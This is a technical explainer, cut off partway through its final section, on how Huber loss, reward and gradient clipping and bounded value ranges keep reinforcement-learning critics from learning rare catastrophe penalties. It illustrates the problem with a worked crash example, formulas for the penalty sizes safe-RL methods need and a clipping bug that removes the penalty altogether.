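# Huber loss, gradient clipping and bounded critics: how they limit the learning of very negative values

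## How a critic learns the value of a catastrophe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that bring more reward over time. Many agents contain a critic, a learned function that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. To make an agent avoid an outcome such as a crash, designers often give that outcome a very large negative reward, called a catastrophe penalty, and rely on the critic to learn that actions leading there are bad. Some routine choices in building and training critics weaken the critic's response to a large penalty, and others prevent it from ever learning the correct value.

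### Returns, targets and errors

A critic estimates the return, the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. A critic may score states, written V(s), or actions in states, written Q(s, a). The name comes from actor-critic methods, in which a separate policy, the actor, chooses the actions and the critic guides its training. Q-learning has no actor, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q. In both cases the agent's behaviour depends on how the critic ranks the actions.

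One way to learn returns is to wait until an episode ends and add up the rewards. Most critics use temporal-difference (TD) learning instead, which Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out in its standard form. After each step the algorithm computes a target, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The TD error δ is the target minus the critic's current estimate, and the algorithm moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target:

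Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ, where δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum is over the actions available in the next state s′. Building targets from the critic's own estimates is called bootstrapping. When an episode ends there is no next state, so the target is the reward alone. A crash that ends the episode therefore gives the critic a target equal to the penalty. With these one-step targets, the crash affects the targets for earlier states only through the critic's estimates for later ones, so an error in its estimate for the last action before a crash spreads backwards to the states that lead up to it.

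Real tasks have too many states for a table of values, so the critic is usually a neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced an influential design, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play seven video games from screen images. The agent kept its last million transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer. Each update averaged over a minibatch of 32 transitions drawn at random from the buffer, which breaks up the correlation between neighbouring moments of play. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) added a target network, an older copy of the critic that computes the targets and is refreshed at intervals, so that a change to the critic does not immediately shift the targets.

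The basic training loss for such a network is the squared error, ½δ². The optimiser uses the gradient of this loss to change the weights. With the target held fixed, the gradient is −δ∇Q, where ∇Q measures how the estimate changes with each weight. The size of the update is therefore proportional to the size of the error.

### The crash example

Suppose an agent chooses one of two actions and the episode ends. The risky action gives a reward of −1000 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The safe action always gives −1. The risky action's expected reward is 0.01 × (−1000) = −10, so a correct critic assigns it a value of −10 and ranks it below the safe action, which has a value of −1.

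Squared error leads to the right answer. If q is the critic's estimate for the risky action, the expected loss and its slope are

L(q) = ½[0.01(−1000 − q)² + 0.99(0 − q)²]

dL/dq = q + 10

The slope is zero at q = −10, the fixed point where the expected update is zero and learning settles. For any distribution of targets with finite variance, the fixed point is the mean target. Mnih and colleagues (2015) note that the expected squared error is the squared distance from the mean target plus the variance of the targets, and that the variance doesn't depend on the weights being trained. In the crash example that variance is 9,900, so even a perfect critic has an average squared error of 9,900 on the risky action. A large critic loss therefore doesn't prove that the critic has failed to learn the penalty.

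At q = −10, an uneventful outcome gives an error of +10 and a crash gives an error of −990. Uneventful outcomes happen 99 times in 100 and crashes once, so they contribute +9.9 and −9.9 to the average error, which cancel. The estimate therefore stays at the correct value only if the rare crash error keeps its full size in the update.

The learned value also depends on whether crashes appear in the data. After 100 tries of the risky action, there is still a 37% chance that no crash has happened, in which case the critic is trained only on zeros. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) makes the same point about rare failures in general, that a method that learns from samples needs many more of them to represent extreme outcomes. Even with plenty of crashes in the buffer, a minibatch of 32 risky transitions contains a crash only about 28% of the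 time.

Replay can also over-represent crashes. Prioritised replay, a common variant, draws transitions with large TD errors more often. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) shows that this distorts the mix of outcomes sampled for the same action. With the paper's priority setting (error size to the power 0.6) and an estimate of −10, crashes would make up about 14% of the risky transitions drawn instead of 1%, and the average target would be near −137. Implementations reweight the updates to offset this, often only in part. The claim that squared error settles at the mean assumes that outcomes reach the critic at their true frequencies.

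The step size α also affects how stable the ranking of the two actions is. With α = 0.1, a single crash takes the estimate from −10 to −109. After 45 tries without a crash, the estimate is back above −1, where the risky action looks better than the safe one. Such a run has a probability of about 64%, so the ranking keeps flipping even though the estimate is right on average. With α = 0.001, the same crash moves the estimate only to about −11 and the ranking holds steady, but the critic learns everything else slowly.

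### Why engineers limit updates

Under squared loss, an error of 1000 produces a gradient 1000 times as large as an error of 1. In a table, the resulting update would change only one entry, but a network uses the same weights to estimate the values of many states, so a large correction after one crash also changes the estimates for unrelated states.

In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues worked out that, in a network with a linear last layer, updates to that layer grow in proportion to the targets, but updates to the layers below grow with the square of the targets, because both the error and the last layer's weights get larger. They also trained a small network to read binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, and on every thousandth sample gave it 65,535. Plain gradient descent did best with a step size of about 0.0003, which was small enough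 to limit the disruption from the rare samples but too small to reduce the error much between them. A version that continually rescaled the targets could take steps ten times as large. This was supervised learning on a toy problem, but it involved the same dilemma over step size as the crash example.

Interference between states is easy to produce even without large penalties. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a DQN agent in one room of a grid world, then moved it to a second room where the best route ran the opposite way. Its performance in the first room collapsed, although the input always included the room number. A linear critic with separate features for each room showed no forgetting. Small changes in value can also have large effects on behaviour. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*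 (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Schaul and colleagues that a single gradient update can change the top-ranked action in a substantial fraction of states.

There are good reasons to limit the size of updates, and practitioners have long done so. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues clipped the TD error to between −1 and 1 and reported that this made training more stable. The theoretical case is strongest when rewards are so erratic that their variance is infinite. For that setting, *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) shows that the errors of ordinary TD learning can fail to shrink and sometimes grow, and proves that gradient clipping restores convergence if the clipping limits follow a carefully chosen schedule. The crash example is less extreme because its variance is large but finite.

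The exact size of a penalty matters when the catastrophe is a matter of chance, because it then determines which action ranks higher. In the crash example, a penalty of −100 would make the two actions equal, and a milder one would make the risky action better. Patterson, Liao and White (2022) argue in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* that the exact size hardly matters, which is persuasive when the catastrophe is certain. In their example, an agent walking along a cliff needs to learn only that stepping off is worse than stepping forward, and squared error wastes the network's limited capacity on learning exactly how bad the fall is.

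Reward clipping can reverse the ranking of two actions. Both DQN papers set every negative reward to −1 during training, and both acknowledge that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. With this clipping, the crash counts as −1, so the risky action is worth −0.01 while the safe action is still worth −1, and even a critic that learns these values perfectly ranks the risky action higher. Dividing every reward by 1000 would have kept the original order, with −0.01 for the risky action and −0.001 for the safe one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses this kind of scaling for a policy that must decide whether to answer a question or abstain. Large penalties for wrong answers dominated the gradient, and scaling all the rewards together bounded the penalty without changing when answering is the better choice.

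### Limits on updates and limits on range

Reward clipping alters the task before the critic sees it. The other common measures act on the critic, in two different ways.

Some methods limit how far one error can move the critic. They include the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and gradient-norm clipping, which scales down any gradient whose length exceeds a set limit. The critic's output can still reach −10 or −1000 with enough updates.

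Limits on range restrict the values a critic can learn. A designer may pass the critic's output through a function with a lower bound, clip the targets to an interval, or use a critic such as C51, which spreads probability over 51 fixed returns. Each method sets a minimum value that longer training does not lower. A bound does no harm when it matches the range of the quantity being estimated. The safety critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) estimates the probability that a course of action is safe, and its output, a sigmoid raised to a fixed power, lies between 0 and 1, as a probability must. Returns have no such natural range, so the designer has to work out suitable bounds from the rewards.

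If the crash is certain, limiting the updates only slows learning, because every error points downwards until the estimate reaches −1000. If the crash is a matter of chance, the limit can also change the value the critic learns. Without a cap, the estimate settles at −10, where rare errors of −990 balance frequent errors of +10. Capping shrinks the rare errors far more than the frequent ones, so the estimate rises until the two balance again.

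Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof give an example like the crash, but with a rare reward instead of a rare penalty. Their risky action gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. A critic trained with squared error learns the mean, 1, while one trained with a Huber loss that becomes linear at an error of 1 learns 1/99. The safe action gives a reward of 2, so the agent chooses correctly with either loss. If the rare outcome were a penalty, the same shift toward zero would make the risky action look better than it is.

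Limiting each sampled error before averaging can move the learned value away from the true mean. Patterson and colleagues instead studied a Huber function applied to the average error of each state. When every state has a separate entry, the solution is still the true mean. Standard deep reinforcement learning code does not use this method because it has only sampled errors available.

The shift also occurs with methods other than the Huber loss. In *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary TD learning, whose updates have no size limit and whose fixed point is exactly the mean, with a method that learns a set of quantiles of the return in steps of bounded size. The average of those quantiles generally settles somewhat off the mean, and the gap shrinks as the number of quantiles grows. With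 the 128 quantiles used in their experiments, the learned value of the risky action in the crash example would be about −7.8. This is still well below −1, so the bias would not change the choice of action in this example.

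## Working out how negative the critic must be able to go

Before choosing a loss or a range for the critic, a designer can work out by hand the lowest return the task can produce and the lowest value the critic must represent for the agent to choose well. The second number is sometimes far closer to zero, so in some tasks the agent can still choose well even if the critic badly underestimates the size of a penalty.

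### The lowest possible return

If every reward is at least r_min and the task can go on forever, the worst possible return comes from receiving r_min at every step, and equals r_min(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_min/(1 − γ). For example, a reward of −1 per step at γ = 0.99 adds up to −100. If episodes stop after at most T steps, the worst case is r_min(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which is about −63 in the same example with T = 100.

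A penalty that ends the episode can occur only once, so it doesn't belong in this formula. Entering −1000 as r_min would give −100,000, a hundred times lower than anything a single crash can cause. An agent that receives r_min for k steps and then crashes with a penalty of −P has a return of

(1 − γ^k) · r_min/(1 − γ) + γ^k · (−P)

This return is a weighted average of r_min/(1 − γ) and −P, so the lower of the two is the lowest possible return. With −1 per step, −1000 for a crash and γ = 0.99, the two numbers are −100 and −1000, so the lowest possible return is −1000. At γ = 0.9999, the step penalties could add up to −10,000, which would then be the lowest possible return.

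If the episode continues after a crash, the penalties accumulate. At γ = 0.99, a −1000 penalty that can recur every ten steps gives a discounted return of about −10,500, before any other negative rewards. The designer therefore has to check whether the environment ends the episode at a crash or only puts the agent back at the start.

These limits apply to single returns, and a critic that learns the mean may never have to output a value that low. In the crash example, it only has to output −10 for the risky action. But its targets still have to reach −1000, and in longer tasks those targets come from the critic's own estimates. Suppose the risky action leads to a skid with probability 0.01 and the crash follows one step later, so the skid is worth −1000. If the critic can't go below −50, the average target for the risky action is about −0.5 and the agent takes the risk, even though the correct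 value of about −10 is within the critic's range.

### When only the order of the actions matters

In Cliff World, the cliff-walking task behind Patterson and colleagues' argument, each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives a large negative reward and sends the agent back to the start.

Suppose a route takes 13 steps, with no discounting and a penalty of −1000 for stepping off. From the start, walking to the goal returns −13, while stepping off first and then walking returns −1013. A critic that could go no lower than −20 would overestimate the second return by almost 1000, but the agent would still walk the right way because −13 is higher than −20. Even if the critic counted the fall as an ordinary step, stepping off first would be valued at −14, which is still worse than −13. The critic's lower limit only has to be below the return for the whole walk. With a limit of −13,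 walking and stepping off would look equally good from the start.

This works because the fall is certain and the agent always takes the action with the highest value, which many agents don't do. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, also rewards the agent for choosing randomly, and a temperature α sets the weight of that reward. Its ideal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so it matters how far apart two values are as well as which is higher. If the critic gives −13 for walking and −20 for stepping off, an agent choosing between the two steps off about once in 1,100 decisions at α = 1, and about one time in three at α = 10. With the full gap of 1000, the chance is negligible at either temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty can bring such an agent within any chosen nonzero tolerance of safety. A critic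 that cuts off the penalty weakens that protection, even where every fall is certain.

### When the size decides

In the crash example, if the critic records each crash as −L, it values the risky action at −0.01L. It therefore ranks the safe action higher only if L is greater than 100, a tenth of the real penalty. With L = 200, the critic values the risky action at −2, a fifth of its true value, and still ranks it below the safe action. With L = 110, the gap between the two actions is only 0.1, so a small estimation error can reverse the ranking.

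More generally, if the risky action raises the probability of a crash by Δp and otherwise gains g, the critic must value a crash below −g/Δp for the agent to avoid that action. In Cliff World, Δp is 1. If the crash probability in the example were 0.001, the threshold would be −1000, which is the full penalty, so even a perfect critic would value the two actions equally. If the critic's value for a crash rises above the threshold, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action switches from never taking the risk to always taking it.

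Patterson and colleagues tested a state with a 1% chance of −1000, but they measured only the accuracy of value predictions, and no choice of action depended on the result. If the ground in Cliff World were slippery, the agent would have to weigh the short path along the edge against a longer one farther from the edge.

Training a system to answer questions or abstain raises the same issue. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −λ and abstaining 0. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this threshold. With a penalty of 99, the system should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. If training reduces the effective penalty to 9, the system answers whenever its confidence exceeds 90%.

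### Sufficient penalties when actions have certain outcomes

Several papers give conditions under which a penalty is large enough to make the best policy safe. The penalty protects the agent only if the critic can represent the values that the proof compares, so each condition also implies a requirement on the critic's range.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that each action has a certain outcome and that rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Some states are already doomed, like a car too close to a pedestrian to stop, and the paper assumes that a doomed agent fails within H* steps whatever it does. After failing, it receives −C at every step forever. An unsafe action can at best collect r_max for H* steps before the penalties begin, while a safe action is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action therefore always has the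 higher value if

[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*]/(1 − γ) < r_min/(1 − γ)

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, the penalty C must exceed about 1.106. Since the penalty repeats forever, the failed state is then worth −C/(1 − γ), or about −110.6. The worst safe behaviour is worth −100, so the critic only needs to represent values about 11% lower than it would without a catastrophe.

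That small margin is essential. If the critic could go no lower than −100, it would value the failed state at −100 and an action leading there ten steps later at 0.99¹⁰ × (−100), or about −90. The agent would then prefer certain failure to a safe course worth −100. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm uses −C/(1 − γ) directly as the value of an unsafe state in its training targets, so its critic must be able to output that value, not just −C.

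The required penalty grows quickly with the delay before failure. With H* = 100 the failed state must be worth less than about −273, and with H* = 500 less than about −15,200. A single −1000 penalty is equivalent to C = 10, which satisfies the condition as long as a doomed agent fails within 229 steps.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a penalty applied once. In deterministic tasks with a limit on the time to failure, some finite penalty is enough, and any larger one also works. In one example, with γ = 0.6, a satellite has to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. It gets a reward of 1 per step for being near the right height, whatever its speed, so it can keep collecting rewards after failure has become unavoidable. Ordinary returns never exceed 2.5, but the penalty has to be 111. At this discount factor, a penalty nine steps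 away is reduced to 1% of its size.

A designer can reduce the range the critic needs by penalising the first event that makes failure inevitable, instead of the final impact. Massiani and colleagues recommend this where two such events are linked. They caution that their proof doesn't cover neural-network critics, in which changing the value of an unsafe state can change the values of safe ones. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments, raising the penalty C reduced safety violations but slowed the learning of the task.

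The same reasoning can apply to the critic's estimates instead of the reward. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), a paper on learning from a fixed dataset, adapts Thomas and colleagues' proof to set a threshold that the critic's estimate for every unsafe action must fall below. The critic's range then has to extend below that threshold.

### Sufficient penalties when actions only change the odds

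None of these guarantees covers the crash example, where the risky action is usually harmless. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to chance outcomes in an appendix, but it gives no usable minimum penalty. They call an action unsafe if its chance of eventual failure is at least p even with the best later choices, and assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C divides by qγ^H − p. Since q can't exceed p, this divisor is negative, and raising C makes the inequality harder to satisfy. A usable minimum is hard to find because an action counted as safe may also fail, with probability just below p. If two actions crash with probabilities of 1% and 0.99%, and the riskier one gains 1, the penalty has to exceed 10,000 to separate them.

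Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, include that difference in probability in their condition. They consider tasks without discounting that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, and call a policy safe if it makes the chance of an unsafe ending as small as possible. Their proposed threshold, the Minmax penalty, is

min{r_min, (r_min − r_max) · D/K}

Here D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. K, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, over all states, in the chance of ending safely, and K is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. The reward for an unsafe ending must be lower than the Minmax penalty.

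The crash example has D = 1, ordinary rewards between −1 and 0, and K = 0.01, because the two actions' chances of a safe ending differ by one percentage point. The threshold is therefore (−1 − 0) × 1/0.01 = −100, which matches the direct calculation. A critic that estimates the mean return must receive crash targets below −100 and give the risky action a value below −1. A critic that represents separate outcomes must be able to represent a crash value below −100.

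The formula is harder to use in larger tasks because K is the minimum over all pairs of different policies. If two policies differ only in an irrelevant choice, K is zero and the formula fails. The 2023 paper also states that any weaker penalty leads to an unsafe policy whatever the task rewards, which can't be right. If the safe action gave a reward of 0 and the risky one −1, the agent would choose the safe action without any penalty. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) corrected this in a later version of *ROSARL*, in which diameter and controllability only bound the true threshold from either side. They also proved that estimating the threshold accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

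In practice, their agents estimate a penalty from the critic. The 2023 algorithm records the lowest and highest state values seen so far. It sets the reward for an unsafe ending to V_min − V_max, or to the lowest observed reward if that is lower. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) also uses the difference between the lowest and highest estimated values. In the 2023 tests on a grid with a lava pit, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes as its movements became more random.

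This estimate amounts to setting K = 1, which suits tasks with deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, the 2023 paper relies on repeated accidents to lower the estimated values and so make the penalty more negative. That doesn't happen in the crash example if the crash has no reward of its own. The state's value stays between −1 and 0, the penalty stays at −1, and a Q-learning agent keeps choosing the risky action, now worth −0.01. Even when accidents do lower the values, the critic's range limits the penalty. If the critic can output only values between −50 and 0, and no observed reward is lower than −50, the penalty can't go below −50, which is half of what the crash example requires.

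## What the Huber loss does to a rare, large penalty

Many deep reinforcement learning programs use the Huber loss in place of squared error. With the usual settings, a critic trained this way values the risky action in the crash example at about −0.01 instead of −10.

### The formula and where it came from

The loss treats an error δ differently depending on whether its size exceeds a threshold κ:

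H(δ) = ½δ² if |δ| ≤ κ

H(δ) = κ(|δ| − ½κ) if |δ| > κ

The two pieces meet at |δ| = κ with the same value and the same slope. The update uses only the slope, which equals δ for small errors and stays at κ or −κ for large ones. Using the Huber loss therefore amounts to clipping the error to between −κ and κ before each update. With κ = 1, an error of −1000 moves the critic as far as an error of −1. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) gives 1 as the usual threshold. Some versions leave out the ½. Patterson and colleagues, for example, write the pieces as δ² and 2κ|δ| − κ², which doubles every update but doesn't change the values learning settles on.

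Peter Huber introduced the loss in 1964 to estimate the centre of a set of measurements when a small fraction are gross errors. One misplaced decimal point can throw an ordinary average far off, and capping each measurement's pull prevents that. If the measurements scatter symmetrically, the cap doesn't bias the estimate, because the pulls from both sides still cancel. In the crash example, a small fraction of values also lie far from the rest, but they are all on one side and are real outcomes.

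The Huber loss entered deep reinforcement learning through DQN. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues clipped the error, which was in effect a Huber loss with κ = 1. They also clipped the rewards, so the crash in our example would count as −1 and give an error within the threshold, where the Huber loss would have made no difference. The loss becomes a problem when a designer removes the reward clipping so that the critic is trained on the full −1000, but leaves κ at 1.

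*Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Data-Driven Estimation of Spectral Properties of Stochastic Koopman Semigroups* (2025) lists the Huber loss and gradient clipping among the standard stabilisers for a DQN agent, and gives the usual reason for the Huber loss, robustness to outliers during early exploration. This makes sense for errors that are large because the critic is still poor, since they shrink as it improves. But errors from chance crashes remain large however much the critic improves, and even a perfect critic has an error of −990 when one happens.

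### When the crash is certain

Suppose an action always gives a return of −1000, the critic stores its value in a table entry that starts at 0, and the step size is 0.001. With squared error, each update removes 0.1% of the remaining error, so the error after n updates is 1000 × 0.999ⁿ. The error falls below 10, or 1% of the penalty, after about 4,600 updates.

With the Huber loss and κ = 1, each update moves the estimate by 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 for as long as the error exceeds 1. Both critics converge to −1000, but the Huber critic takes 990/0.001 = 990,000 updates to reach −990, about 215 times as many as the squared-error critic. Doubling the penalty would double the number of updates the Huber critic needs to come within 1%, while the squared-error critic would still need about 4,600.

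These counts include only updates that use the crash. If one in 1,000 transitions in the replay buffer is a crash, the Huber critic has to process about 990 million transitions, one at a time. The counts also assume plain gradient steps, and would be different with an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient.

The agent can behave well long before its estimate is accurate. If the alternative is a safe action worth −1, the agent ranks the two actions correctly once its estimate for the penalized action drops below −1. This takes two updates with squared error and about 1,000 with the Huber loss. With one-step targets, though, the value estimates for earlier states also lag.

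### When the crash is a matter of chance

Let q be the critic's estimate for the risky action in the crash example, somewhere between −κ and 0. An uneventful outcome gives an error of 0 − q, which is smaller than κ and keeps its full size. A crash gives an error of −1000 − q, which the loss cuts to −κ. Learning settles where the average clipped error is zero:

0.99 × (−q) + 0.01 × (−κ) = 0

q = −κ/99

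For a rare crash with probability p, the same steps give q = −κp/(1 − p). With κ = 1, the critic learns −0.0101, about a thousandth of the correct value. It learns the safe action's value of −1 exactly, so the agent chooses the risky action, whose learned value is higher. Longer training doesn't help, because the expected loss is convex and, as Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof note for their rare reward of 100, has only one minimum.

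The table gives the results for several thresholds, with the time needed to learn a certain crash for comparison.

| κ | Updates to bring a certain −1000 within 1% | Value learned for the risky action (correct: −10) | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990,000 | −0.01 | Risky |
| 10 | 99,000 | −0.10 | Risky |
| 99 | 11,400 | −1.00 | Tie |
| 200 | 7,000 | −2.02 | Safe |
| 500 | 4,900 | −5.05 | Safe |
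| 990 or more | 4,600 | −10.00 | Safe |

The agent prefers the risky action for any κ below 99. The bias disappears only at κ = 990, the size of the crash error when the estimate is correct, and at that setting the loss no longer reduces the crash error at all. With a step size of 0.1, one crash moves a settled estimate by 0.1 at κ = 1, by 20 at κ = 200 and by 99 at κ = 990, which is also how far squared error would move it. Once the critic has settled, the Huber loss therefore gives no protection against sudden jumps if κ is large enough to learn the exact mean. A designer who only needs the right ranking can choose a κ somewhere above 99 and keep part of that protection.

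The size of the penalty doesn't appear in the formula. If a designer sees the agent taking the risk and raises the penalty from −1000 to −1,000,000, the correct value of the risky action falls from −10 to −10,000, but the critic still learns −0.0101. However large the penalty, the agent will prefer a safe action worth −1 only if the threshold κ exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 99 for a 1% chance of a crash and 999 for a 0.1% chance.

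If the uneventful outcome brings a nonzero reward, the estimate settles the same distance, κp/(1 − p), below that reward. The critic can therefore overestimate the value of a task. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof changed the rewards of five small video games so that each positive reward dropped by 30 with probability 0.02 and otherwise rose by about 0.61, which kept the average the same. They trained with squared error, which stays sensitive to large errors. A critic fitted to those rewards with a Huber loss and κ = 1 would have settled only about 0.02 below the raised reward, and so overestimated every positive reward by about 0.59.

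Ordinary returns usually vary, and if they vary by much more than κ, their spread determines how far the penalty shifts the learned value. If the uneventful outcomes of the risky action are spread evenly between −50 and 50 instead of always being 0, the correct value is still −10, but the Huber critic learns a value of about −0.5 for any κ up to about 49. That is 50 times as far below zero as −0.01, but still not low enough for the agent to choose the safe action.

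### From the mean towards the median

The Huber estimate is also the ordinary mean of the outcomes after each outlier has been moved in to exactly κ from the estimate. With κ = 1 and an estimate of −0.0101, a crash counts as −1.0101, and 1% of −1.0101 is −0.0101. If the crash is certain, the estimate can still reach −1000, because the crash's counted value falls along with the estimate. A rare crash never counts as much worse than −1, because the uneventful outcomes keep the estimate near 0.

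Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, proves that the learned value does not change when the distribution of outcomes more than κ away from it changes, provided those outcomes stay more than κ away on the same side. He considers this useful for forecasting the broad centre of a distribution whose extremes are hard to model. Taggart's employer, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, scores temperature forecasts with the Huber loss partly because it judged that a 9°C error would hurt its reputation little more than an 8°C error. Taggart also connects the loss to investment decisions in which profits and losses are capped. The designer of a catastrophe penalty instead wants a loss of 1000 to count ten times as much as a loss of 100.

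The value that minimises the Huber loss approaches the mean target as κ grows and the median as κ shrinks towards zero. The mean minimises squared error, while the median minimises absolute error, whose gradient has the same magnitude whatever the size of the error. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that the median may be reasonable to learn in deep reinforcement learning because it is robust to errors from approximation and bootstrapping. But the median outcome of the risky action is 0, as it would be for any penalty with a probability below one half.

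If the crash is more likely than not, the median is −1000 and the learned value is too low instead of too high. With κ = 1, a 40% chance of a crash gives a learned value of −0.67 instead of the correct −400, and a 60% chance gives −999.3 instead of −600. At exactly 50%, the gradients from the two outcomes cancel everywhere between −999 and −1, so the estimate can settle anywhere in that range.

A larger κ reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) describes this trade-off for a related problem, estimating the average of the worst outcomes when the noise is skewed towards large losses. The paper recommends calibrating the threshold carefully to balance the two errors.

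### Reward scale and prioritised sampling

Whether a threshold of 1 is small or large depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 1000 and keeping κ = 1 has the same effect as setting κ = 1000 in the original units. The critic then learns the correct scaled values of −0.01 for the risky action and −0.001 for the safe one.

Automatic scaling may not shrink the targets enough. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that trains its critic with the Huber loss and divides the targets by the average absolute reward in the replay buffer. In the crash example, that average is about 10 if the agent always takes the risky action and 1 if it always takes the safe one. A threshold of 1 on the scaled targets therefore corresponds to between 1 and 10 in the original units, far below the 99 needed. The penalty is the reason the targets need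 scaling, but it is too rare to raise the average much.

That agent also uses prioritised sampling, which can offset the Huber bias. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that absolute error, with transitions sampled in proportion to the size of their errors, gives the same average update direction as squared error with uniform sampling. At an estimate of −10, crashes have errors of 990 and uneventful outcomes have errors of 10, so prioritised sampling makes crashes half of all draws. With κ = 1, each crash lowers the estimate by as much as each uneventful outcome raises it, so the updates cancel on average at −10, the correct mean.

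Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's main experiments use a weaker priority, the error size to the power 0.6. With this priority and no reweighting, the estimate settles at about −0.75, so the agent still prefers the risky action. Full reweighting cancels the priority's unintended benefit and returns the estimate to −0.01.

### When the risk recurs at every step

The crash example ends after one action, so its targets never change. When targets are bootstrapped, they shift as the value estimates change, and Patterson and colleagues point out that DQN's clipped update then doesn't minimise any known loss. They call its fixed point an open question, though one can still work out a simple case by hand.

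Suppose an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of a crash, which gives a reward of −1000 and ends the episode. There are no other rewards and no discounting. The chance of crashing at some point is about 63.4%, so the correct value at the start is about −634. With one-step targets and κ = 1, the Huber loss limits the gradient from a crash to a magnitude of 1. For each crash there are on average 99 uneventful steps, which pull the state's estimate back towards the next state's estimate. Each estimate therefore settles only 1/99 below the next, and over 100 steps this gives a value at the start of about −1.01.

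If the critic learned from complete returns instead, 63% of its targets would be −1000 and its estimate for the first state would settle at about −999.4. How the designer builds the targets therefore determines whether the task looks nearly harmless or almost certain to end in a crash, even with the same loss and threshold.

### The coding error that removes the penalty

The DQN paper's remark about clipping the error has also led to a programming mistake that is worse for a catastrophe penalty than the Huber loss. The AI company OpenAI (2017) described it when it released its own implementation of DQN. A programmer who reads that the error should lie between −1 and 1 can clip it in the gradient, which gives the Huber loss, or clip it inside the loss itself. Clipping inside the loss looks more natural, but the loss becomes

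½[clip(δ, −1, 1)]²

For any error larger than 1, this expression equals ½ regardless of the critic's estimate. Its gradient is therefore zero for the transitions where the critic is most wrong.

In the crash example, the estimate starts at 0, so a crash gives an error of −1000. The loss is capped at ½, so its gradient there is zero and the crash produces no update. The critic learns only from the uneventful outcomes and stays at 0. A larger penalty or longer training would not change this. Even if the crash were certain, the estimate would never move, whereas the Huber loss would eventually bring it to −1000.

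The training loss doesn't reveal the problem either. With the coding error, the average loss on the risky action is 0.005, which looks like excellent convergence. The average loss is about 10 for a critic that has settled under a correct Huber loss with κ = 1, and 4,950 for a perfect critic under squared error.

OpenAI reported that clipping the error inside the loss had hurt performance in one DQN implementation. It also found subtle bugs in six of the ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms it sampled, and it classed those that ignored the gradients on some examples as mild. With a catastrophe penalty, such a bug is serious because the ignored examples are the crashes. OpenAI recommended checking that the gradients look as expected, and here a single crash transition is enough for that check. If the estimate is 0 and the target is −1000, the gradient of the loss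 with respect to the estimate should be 1000 under squared error and κ under the Huber loss. If it is zero, the program is probably clipping the error inside the loss.

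## Choosing the Huber threshold: experiments and corrections

To help the critic learn a rare penalty, a designer can drop the Huber loss, raise its threshold, apply the cap to a different quantity or sample crashes more often. Researchers have tried all of these, but mostly on tasks without a rare catastrophe.

### Huber loss and squared error on standard benchmarks

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) trained DQN agents on 60 Atari games, using each loss with two optimisers, RMSProp and Adam. They ran every combination five times per game. Both optimisers divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, and Adam also averages recent gradients to smooth their direction.

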